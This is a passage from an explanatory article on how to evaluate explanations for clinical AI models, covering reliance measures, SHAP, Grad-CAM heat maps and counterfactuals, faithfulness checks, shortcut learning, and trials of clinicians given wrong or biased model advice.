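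Weight of advice does not show whether the doctor was right to move towards the model's estimate. In their fetal-age study, Nicolson and colleagues proposed a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance that also takes into account whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the doctor's first one. If the expert panel's dose is 28 units, the model was 2 units off and the doctor 8, so the move was appropriate. If the panel's dose is 22, the doctor's first dose was closer, so the same move was over-reliance. A doctor who chooses doses for 50 patients and shows appropriate reliance in 33 cases, under-reliance in 10 and over-reliance in 7 scores 66%, 20% and 14%.

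The measure counts a move of half a unit the same as a move of ten, and it depends on the direction of the move rather than the accuracy of the final dose. Suppose the panel's dose is 24, the doctor's first dose was 4 units off and the model's was 6 units off. Moving toward the model to 26 counts as over-reliance, even though the final dose is only 2 units off. Averaging two imperfect estimates is often sensible, so researchers should also report the final error.

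For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest measures are the share of wrong predictions that people follow (over-reliance) and the share of right ones that they reject (under-reliance). In the invented example, these are 60% and 10% with the prediction alone. But a doctor who had decided to treat before seeing the model recommend treatment has not necessarily relied on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used measures that leave out such agreement. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they were first wrong and the model was right. A doctor who switches in 12 of 20 such cases scores 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were first right and the model was wrong. If the same doctor does so in 2 of 5 such cases, the score is 40%.

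These measures require participants to decide before they see the prediction, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Deciding first may itself change the result. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, participants completed every case alone before seeing any predictions, because people who have just stated a decision might be less inclined to follow the model. On a ward, an alert may arrive before the doctor has formed any view. To imitate this, researchers can skip the first decision, randomly assign clinicians to the three conditions, and compare how often each group follows right and wrong predictions. However, they can't calculate weight of advice without the first decisions.

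### Order, repetition and too few errors

He and colleagues showed their doctors the same patients in every condition, at least a week apart, and always showed the explanation last. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from practice or memory. This is a common problem. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, reports breaks of one week to six months between readings, and four studies in which readers revised their first answers without a break.

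*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a better arrangement. The researchers divided the brain scans into two sets, and in each of two sessions the nine readers had AI help with only one set. With three conditions, researchers could use three sets of cases and rotate them, so that every set appears in every condition and no condition always comes last. Even with rotation, a clinician who has seen 30 explanations may judge later predictions differently when those come without explanations. Using a separate group of clinicians for each condition avoids this problem but requires more clinicians.

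If each condition uses a different patient, randomising the order of conditions does not separate the effect of the explanations from differences between patients. Kraft and colleagues randomised the order but used one sleep recording per condition. When the professionals used the model to check their finished work, they performed about 30% better with explanations than without. But the model also performed best on the recording used with explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the recording.

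When the model's mistakes appear in a session can also affect how much people trust it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, note that in an earlier experiment, people who saw correct predictions first came to rely on the model too much, while those who saw errors first came to distrust it. In their own two experiments, 713 lay people reviewed boxes that supposedly marked where a model had found a face in a blurred photograph. Moving most of the errors to the start or end of a session only slightly changed how much people agreed with the model. Randomising the order of cases takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to risk even a small effect.

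A shortage of wrong predictions is harder to fix. The five radiologists in the X-ray study read only four cancers with the wrong label, which gave 20 readings per condition. When the AI also drew boxes around suspicious areas on the X-rays it called abnormal, the radiologists' miss rate for these cancers was 20.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.4% to 39.6%. An experiment needs almost 100 readings of wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, which is the rise seen with the doubt-raising explanation. It needs almost 400 to detect a rise from 40% to 50%.

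Those figures assume that every reading is independent, but readings by the same clinician tend to be similar. If each clinician reads ten wrong predictions and the correlation between their readings is 0.1, each group needs about 19 clinicians instead of ten. Readings of the same case are also similar, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Mishra and colleagues allowed for both in their statistical model and found that accuracy varied widely between cars but hardly at all between participants. They would not have learned much about other cars by adding participants. For the same reason, a study with hundreds of clinicians and three wrong predictions mainly shows how clinicians respond to those three.

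### Vignettes, real care and ratings

Most such experiments use vignettes, written descriptions or stored images of patients whose care the participants can't affect. Vignettes let researchers include wrong predictions without hurting anyone, but they also remove the consequences of participants' decisions. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. On the eight X-rays that the AI wrongly called abnormal, the radiologists recommended unnecessary follow-up 86.0% of the time when they thought the result would be kept and 80.5% when they thought it would be deleted. A real record, with the threat of a lawsuit, may change decisions more than this imaginary one did. The participants are also often unrepresentative. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed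 used lay people.

In real care, researchers can't ethically insert wrong predictions, and they often have no independent way to tell which predictions were wrong. The systematic review that covered the strep throat study also describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had seen the list before choosing, so this figure measures agreement and is weak evidence of accuracy. Treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong, because a patient who receives antibiotics early may never develop the sepsis that the model predicted.

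A developer therefore needs both kinds of study. Vignettes can show whether clinicians catch known errors, and a trial in real care can show whether they open the explanation, how often they override the model and what happens to patients. Research so far has rarely measured patient outcomes. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), and only four of the 26 about treatment decisions judged success by patients' clinical outcomes.

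Asking clinicians whether they like or trust an explanation is much cheaper, which partly explains why it is popular. Of the 57 studies in that review that measured trust, 41 used participants' ratings, and only six checked whether trust matched the system's actual performance. Ratings predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Even if ratings perfectly predicted how often people follow advice, they would not show whether the advice people followed was correct.

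The insulin study shows how ratings can mislead. Average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without the model to 7.79 with the recommendation and 8.49 with the explanation. Senior doctors also became more confident, although their doses hardly improved. Seven of Kraft and colleagues' eight sleep professionals said they would adopt the system with few or no changes, which is useful to know when designing a product people must be willing to use. But clinicians could rate the persuasive explanation in the invented example equally well while failing to catch 24 more errors.

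## Computing and checking feature scores, heat maps and counterfactuals

Experiments with clinicians are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to first check whether an explanation accurately describes the model. Developers can do much of this on a computer, but to choose the right checks, they need to know how the software computes each kind of explanation and which errors that explanation could reveal.

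### Feature scores

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe SHAP as a widely used method that is often considered the gold standard for explaining individual predictions. SHAP relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. SHAP uses this rule to divide the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk among the patient's data items.

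Suppose a model predicts the risk of a stroke from BMI and blood pressure. With neither known, it predicts the average risk of 10%. The prediction is 16% with only BMI known, 20% with only blood pressure known, and 34% with both. What each item adds depends on which comes first, so the Shapley value averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Points added by BMI | Points added by blood pressure |
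|---|---|---|
| BMI first | 6 | 18 |
| Blood pressure first | 14 | 10 |
| Average (the score) | 10 | 14 |

The two scores add up to 24 points, which is exactly the gap between 10% and 34%. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i. With two features, this share is always one half.

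The scores don't show that the combination of BMI and blood pressure matters, which a doctor might want to know. BMI alone adds 6 points, blood pressure alone adds 10, and having both adds another 8. The Shapley value splits those 8 points equally, so the chart shows 10 for BMI and 14 for blood pressure.

Most models can't make a prediction with a value missing, so SHAP imitates an unknown BMI by filling in BMIs from other patients and averaging the predictions. This can create impossible patients, such as someone who weighs 130 kg and has a BMI of 20, and the model's predictions for them may be meaningless. The number of feature combinations also grows quickly. The York diabetes predictor's 20 features have more than a million, so the software usually approximates the scores. LIME, the main alternative, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, records the model's prediction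 for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP's scores can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, who are often the ones a doctor most wants help with.

Even an exact score describes the model, not the cause of the disease. The 14 points for blood pressure do not mean that a drug which normalised it would cut the patient's risk by 14 points. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. Their risk was lower because they usually received more aggressive care. A negative score for asthma would have described that model correctly, and a doctor would probably have spotted the problem, because doctors know that asthma is not protective. A misleading score for sodium, one of the most influential features in Ozturk's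 heart-attack model, would be much harder to spot. Feature scores are therefore best at revealing errors that contradict what the reader already knows.

### Heat maps

Many heat maps use gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if some number inside the model rose slightly. The best-known method, Grad-CAM, works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of pattern detectors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses one such network. The network's last layers reduce a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray to a 10-by-10 grid. For each cell in the grid, the network records how strongly it detected each of 1,024 patterns.

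Grad-CAM gives each pattern a weight, the gradient of the diagnosis's score with respect to that pattern's strength, averaged over the grid. In each cell, it multiplies every pattern's strength by its weight and adds up the results. It then sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it in. If there were only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with strengths of 4 and 1 would get 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and show up brightly. A cell with strengths of 1 and 5 would get 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and stay blank, even though it counted against the diagnosis.

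The addition also discards information about which patterns made a cell bright, so the map shows where the evidence was but not what it was. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists such drains among the features that models have wrongly learned to rely on. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the model detected either the collapse or the drain. A heat map can therefore reveal that a model relies on something in the wrong place, such as a label in the corner of the image, but it is much less likely to reveal that the model relies on the wrong feature in the right place.

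Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for the convolutional network in their study, the cells of the Grad-CAM heat map add up to the model's own score for the diagnosis, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, before Grad-CAM removes the negative totals. The map shows how that score is spread over the image, so it isn't an independent check on the diagnosis. When the model is confidently wrong, the map will also show strong evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

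### Counterfactuals

To find a counterfactual, the software searches for altered data x′ that are as close as possible to the patient's data x but lead to a different prediction:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to prediction(x′) ≠ prediction(x).

Which counterfactual is closest to the patient depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose a unit is a typical difference between patients, and two changes would each turn a high-risk label into a low-risk one. The first lowers blood pressure by 2 units, and the second lowers blood pressure and BMI by 1.2 units each.

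| Measure of distance | Blood pressure only | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed (L0) | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the changes (L1) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The first change is smaller by the top two measures and the second by the bottom two. Jia and colleagues, who built the ventilator safety case, note that researchers most often use L1 because it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to understand. They suggest L2 for testing whether a model is robust. A counterfactual should also be plausible. An unrestricted search might return one in which the patient is ten years younger, so developers have to fix some features and limit the others to realistic values. Showing several counterfactuals also helps, since a single one can imply that there is only one way to change the prediction.

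The advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone can feed the altered data back into the model and confirm that the prediction changes. They can expose a prediction that is fragile, such as a high-risk label that disappears if BMI falls by 0.1, or one that depends on something irrelevant. For images, an image generator has to produce the altered version. *RoentMod* (2025) applies this idea to chest X-rays to find features that a model wrongly relies on. The generator must change only what the developer intended. If erasing a chest drain also re-expanded the collapsed lung, nobody could tell which change had altered the prediction.

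Jia and colleagues go too far when they suggest that counterfactuals could help a clinician judge whether a change in treatment would have the desired effect on a patient, because the model has learned only associations. In their example, one of the five changes that reversed the prediction was a different ventilator mode. Doctors probably switch modes when a patient is already recovering, so switching early might change the prediction without making the patient more ready to breathe unaided.

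### Randomising the model's weights

A developer can test a heat map by replacing the trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers. This erases what the model learned about disease, so a faithful heat map should change completely. A map that stays the same probably reflects the edges and shapes in the image, and it would look convincing on an X-ray whatever the model had learned.

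In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heat-map methods by randomising a network layer by layer. A method passed if its maps after randomisation were no more similar to the originals than maps of two different patients were to each other. Five methods failed on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and two failed on X-rays of pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed both times. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, failed both times, although its maps matched the diseased areas better than those of any other method. A developer who chose a method by how sensible its maps looked might well have picked XRAI.

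Newer methods can fail too. In a veterinary study, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising a network's last block changed the predicted disease for a third to two thirds of the images. Maps from the LeGrad method hardly changed, with correlations above 0.93 between the old and new versions. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM passed on both of their chest X-ray models, with correlations close to zero. Passing is a minimum requirement, because it shows only that a map depends on the model in some way.

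### Comparing heat maps with expert markings

Another common check is whether a heat map highlights the disease. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the area that radiologists outlined. Chapagai and colleagues ran this test on 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% with the convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Radiologists who marked a single point had a hit rate of 88.8%. The hit rate varied greatly with the disease. For the convolutional network, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi.

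Heat maps can easily achieve high hit rates for findings like an enlarged heart, because the heart is large and always in roughly the same place. To account for this kind of predictability, Arun and colleagues averaged the outlines of collapsed lungs from other patients and used the result as a fixed map for every patient. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the fixed map scored 0.142. Of the eight heat-map methods, only XRAI scored significantly higher, at 0.224, and four scored significantly lower. A network trained to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.404, so a hospital that wants to show doctors where the disease is should use a model built for that purpose.

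Some evidence supports heat maps. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps resembled a radiologist's gaze about as closely as another radiologist's gaze did. But this resemblance does not show that the model used the same evidence as the radiologists, nor would a mismatch show that the map was wrong.

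Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI scans. The network was right 93.6% of the time, but the brightest point of its heat map fell inside the tumour in only 27.2% of cases. For pituitary tumours, the figures were 94.9% and 7.1%. The maps may have been faulty. But earlier research had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other clues, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows, so the maps may have correctly shown that the network mostly ignored the tumour.

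Akter and colleagues then trained the network to give consistent heat maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The hit rate rose to 36.0%, but tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. A deletion test removes the parts of the image that are brightest on the heat map first and records how fast the model's confidence falls. A faithful map should make it fall quickly. The new maps did slightly worse on this test, but slightly better on a similar test that restores the brightest parts first.

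A weakness of deletion tests is that the developer has to replace the deleted parts with something. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven heat-map methods on breast MRI scans. When they painted the deleted parts black, the model's average confidence during deletion was almost the same with Grad-CAM (0.347) as with random deletion (0.355), probably because a scan with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so confidence drops wherever the squares are. When they instead made the model ignore the deleted parts, average confidence was 0.336 with Grad-CAM and 0.512 with random deletion. The best heat-map method also depended on how they did the deletion. Developers who report a single faithfulness score should say how they obtained it, and preferably try more than one way.

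A hospital that wants a safety measure most needs to know whether the heat maps look different when the model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays from the United States and Vietnam, where between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were false. For each finding, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a false one 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. The corresponding figure for the model's own confidence was 65%. Adding the heat-map measure to a confidence-based warning system did not meaningfully improve it at any hospital.

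In Hanoi it made the warnings for the convolutional network worse. More concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to accompany errors at the training hospital, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct findings, so the system adjusted its warnings in the wrong direction. Discarding the less confident half of the positive findings in Hanoi cut the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%, while discarding the half with the less concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%.

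This is strong evidence against using heat maps as an automatic alarm, but it doesn't rule out that they could help a human reader. The measure accepts any highlight within the chest, so a map that highlighted the wrong lung would pass. A radiologist might notice that error, but no radiologists took part in the study, so it can't show how often they would.

### Planting a known shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, list real examples, including a melanoma detector that reacted to surgeons' pen marks on the skin and a hip-fracture model that based its diagnoses mainly on patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Ordinary testing often misses shortcuts because, as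 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, the test data usually contain the same ones as the training data, so the model still gets the right answers.

Developers rarely know what shortcuts a real model has learned, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has revealed them. Developers can instead plant a shortcut themselves and check whether the explanation reveals it. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained models to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge to between 0% and 100% of the images with the disease. The more images they altered, the better the models scored on similarly altered test images. With every diseased image altered, the AUC was almost 1, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have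 preferred the worst model.

Sun and colleagues then checked how much of the planted feature fell within the most highlighted tenth of each image. SHAP, which scores patches of the image the same way it scores data items, did best among the post-hoc methods. It was very good at finding tags but poor at finding the bright lines. Attri-Net, an interpretable model that bases its diagnosis directly on its own heat maps, had the best overall balance and was the only one to highlight the lines clearly. Guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, highlighted the planted features about as much when the model did not rely on them as when it did. Yet it had passed Arun and colleagues' randomisation check, so developers need to run both checks.

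These results look more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues, partly because the tests differed. Sun and colleagues used only images where adding the planted feature had changed the prediction, and they knew where the feature was. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the maps of a model that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81, but those of a model that did not rely on it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A researcher can see that difference by comparing the two sets of maps, which a clinician with only one map cannot do.

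*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured how well explanations distinguish models that rely on a shortcut from models that do not. It found that explanations often contain a lot of information about this difference, but in forms that people can't perceive. This suggests that software should do some of the searching for shortcuts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that look for unusual explanations across a whole dataset and then retrieve similar cases for a developer to inspect, and applies them to four medical tasks.

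A planted tag is also an easy test, because a person can recognise it once the heat map highlights it. Some real shortcuts are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites research showing that models can predict a patient's race from medical images even though experts can't see any sign of it. If a model used that signal to predict disease, its heat map might highlight ordinary tissue, and nobody would have reason to object.

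### When methods disagree

Developers can also run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME using their measure of how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.79, but LIME correlated much more weakly with both, between 0.06 and 0.45. For the vision transformer, SHAP and LIME agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM differed from both. Agreement between two methods on one model is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on another.

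Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Grad-CAM describes activity inside the network, while LIME describes how the prediction changes when parts of the image are removed, so both could be accurate. But a clinician who sees only one of them will probably take it as the reason for the prediction. Methods that agree may share a flaw, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

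Explanations can also change when the developer retrains the model. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice on the X-rays of collapsed lungs and compared the heat maps from the two versions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. Some of the difference may faithfully reflect the models, because two equally accurate models can work differently. A hospital should still repeat the checks after every update, and clinicians may find that the explanations for a familiar kind of patient have changed.

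Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked clinicians what they thought of such disagreements between explanation methods. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units and showed them a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate. For each of two real patients, the screen listed the three main factors behind the alert according to two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's ordinary alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

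The disagreement did not much concern the clinicians, as long as the alert was accurate. Most saw an alert as a prompt to examine the patient, and they expected to find the cause themselves. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". A few clinicians worried about confusing factors, and a senior doctor said information out of context was enough "to make me less certain". Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a system more when it matched their own reasoning.

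Their attitude is reasonable for the cases they saw, but both alerts were correct. The study can't show what clinicians would do if two methods gave conflicting reasons for a false alert, which is when the explanation would matter most as a safety measure. The preference for explanations that match one's own reasoning is also risky. One senior doctor said that one method made more sense because "it fits with my ground truth". If clinicians choose between conflicting explanations this way, each may pick the one that supports what they already believed, even if it misrepresents the model. Developers should therefore investigate disagreements before release instead of leaving them to clinicians.

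## What clinicians decided when shown feature scores and heat maps

Computational checks cannot show whether an explanation leads clinicians to override wrong predictions. One of the largest tests of heat maps is a randomised trial that ran in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023. Its 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital inpatients. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, with each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was the cause.

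### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong places

Participants diagnosed two patients without a model, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For another six patients, they saw a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see heat maps as well. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. The biased model's heat maps highlighted regions of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a clinician who read them critically had a good reason to doubt its predictions.

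The table shows how far accuracy rose or fell from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Because the trial had a prediction-only group, the difference between the two columns is the effect of the heat maps. With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could be due to chance.

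The trial is strong evidence that heat maps did not make the biased model safe. Even at the favourable end of the interval, participants who saw them were 4.9 points less accurate than they had been with no model. It is much weaker evidence that the heat maps were useless. The data do not exclude a gain of 7.2 points, which would have recovered almost two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model, compared with a fifth at the central estimate.

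Half of the predictions in the trial came from the biased model, and a hospital would hope for a much smaller share. If that share is b, a model without heat maps changes average accuracy by

2.9 × (1 − b) − 11.3 × b,

which is positive only if b is below about 20%. With heat maps, the limit rises to about 33%. These limits are rough, since they use the central estimates, but they show how a hospital could be misled. Heat maps might make a model look beneficial on average while most of the harm from each biased prediction remained.

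### Feature scores beside a wrong recommendation

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested feature explanations with 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. Each clinician's choice was scored using the experts' most common rating of that drug for that patient.

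Every clinician saw five scenarios without a recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers invented the recommendations and made a third of them wrong. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for example, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which guidelines say should not be preferred for such patients. Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with four items from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes.

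| Explanation | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Items from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation and significantly lower, 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with items from the patient's history. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but that comparison mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the wrong recommendation. When a wrong recommendation came without an explanation, the clinicians scored 0.298, which was not significantly different from 0.262. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that feature explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and it leaves open whether they did extra harm.

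The clinicians' own ratings would not have revealed the problem. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly more helpful when shown with items from the patient's history than with no explanation (3.48 against 3.38 out of 5), although this difference could also be due to chance. Their confidence in their choices was nearly the same whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent.

Clinicians also lost points by relying too little on the recommendations. Always choosing the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 with recommendations and 0.357 without them. However, 0.357 is a very low score for a group made up mostly of psychiatrists. All five experts came from the northeastern United States, and some of the "wrong" choices may reflect real disagreement about how to treat depression.

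Intensive-care doctors face a similar problem with sepsis, because nobody knows the best dose of fluid or of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 of these doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for patients described on a screen. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's recommended doses, or the recommended doses with the data items that most influenced the model's recommendation.

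Doctors who saw the model's recommended doses prescribed amounts of fluid that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those prescribed by doctors who saw no advice. When doctors also saw an explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. For vasopressors, the average difference was the same with and without the explanation. The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained recommendations more closely.

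This is good evidence that the explanation did not make the model more persuasive overall. It is little evidence about safety, because Nagendran and colleagues did not know the best dose and so could not tell good advice from bad. An explanation that drew doctors towards good recommendations and away from bad ones might have left the model's average influence unchanged.

### When agreement counts as accuracy

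The most encouraging of the larger experiments tested only correct advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each doctor reviewed eight patient cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist on the research team wrote all the advice and added the arrows, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

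The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be chance. But the doctors answered by agreeing or disagreeing with a suggested diagnosis that was always correct, so the higher accuracy means only that they agreed more often. The experiment didn't test whether arrows would also make them agree more often with a wrong diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice to test an ideal situation. They expect that their participants would have failed to reject wrong advice, as doctors often did in an earlier experiment with the same cases.

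It is also unclear whether this result applies to AI advice, because the gain of 5.7 points combines doctors who thought the advice came from a machine with doctors who thought it came from a colleague. In the researchers' statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of agreeing by 2.3 when the advice supposedly came from a radiologist, but only by about 1.3 when it supposedly came from AI. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the arrows worked especially well for AI advice.

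The sleep-scoring study by Kraft and colleagues has a less obvious version of the same weakness. It found a 30% improvement with explanations when professionals used the model to check finished work. That figure is based on the F1 score, which is high only if a person marks most of the real awakenings and few false ones. The researchers divided each professional's score by the model's score on the same recording, so the 30% measures how much closer people came to the model's performance.

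The professionals' own average score rose much less, from 0.52 without explanations to 0.59 with them. The rest of the improvement arose because, during the hours that the professionals marked, the model scored lower on the recording with explanations (0.66) than on the one without (0.75). Over the whole night, it had done slightly better on the recording with explanations. When the professionals had the model's help from the start, their average score was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58).

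All these scores compare the professionals' markings with clinical labels of the kind used to train the model. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus standard by combining the unaided markings of the eight professionals and the original clinician. Against this consensus, the professionals scored 0.57 both before and after seeing the model's suggestions. After seeing them, they found about 13 more real awakenings on average but added about 34 more false ones. The consensus somewhat favours unaided work because it includes the professionals' own unaided markings. Still, the unchanged score suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from people adopting the model's style of marking.

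The explanations may have encouraged the professionals to add awakenings the model suggested. They generally added more of these when the explanations were on the screen, and they rarely deleted anything with or without them. The researchers conclude that people could not reliably tell the model's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. The screen with explanations also showed the model's confidence and the threshold it used, so the study can't isolate the effect of the feature scores.

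### Catching unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Clinicians can be good at catching wrong advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had invented these doses and made two of the six recommendations unsafe by setting them far too high or far too low. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

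The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe doses rises to 92% if it includes those for which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

The explanations probably contributed little to this result. The screen offered four kinds of explanation, including the five most important data items and the three most influential training cases. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI's recommendation 37% more often when it was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or look back more at the chart or the monitor. They may only have compared the recommended dose with the one they had just chosen. Festor and colleagues had no prediction-only group, so they can't rule out that the explanations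 helped.

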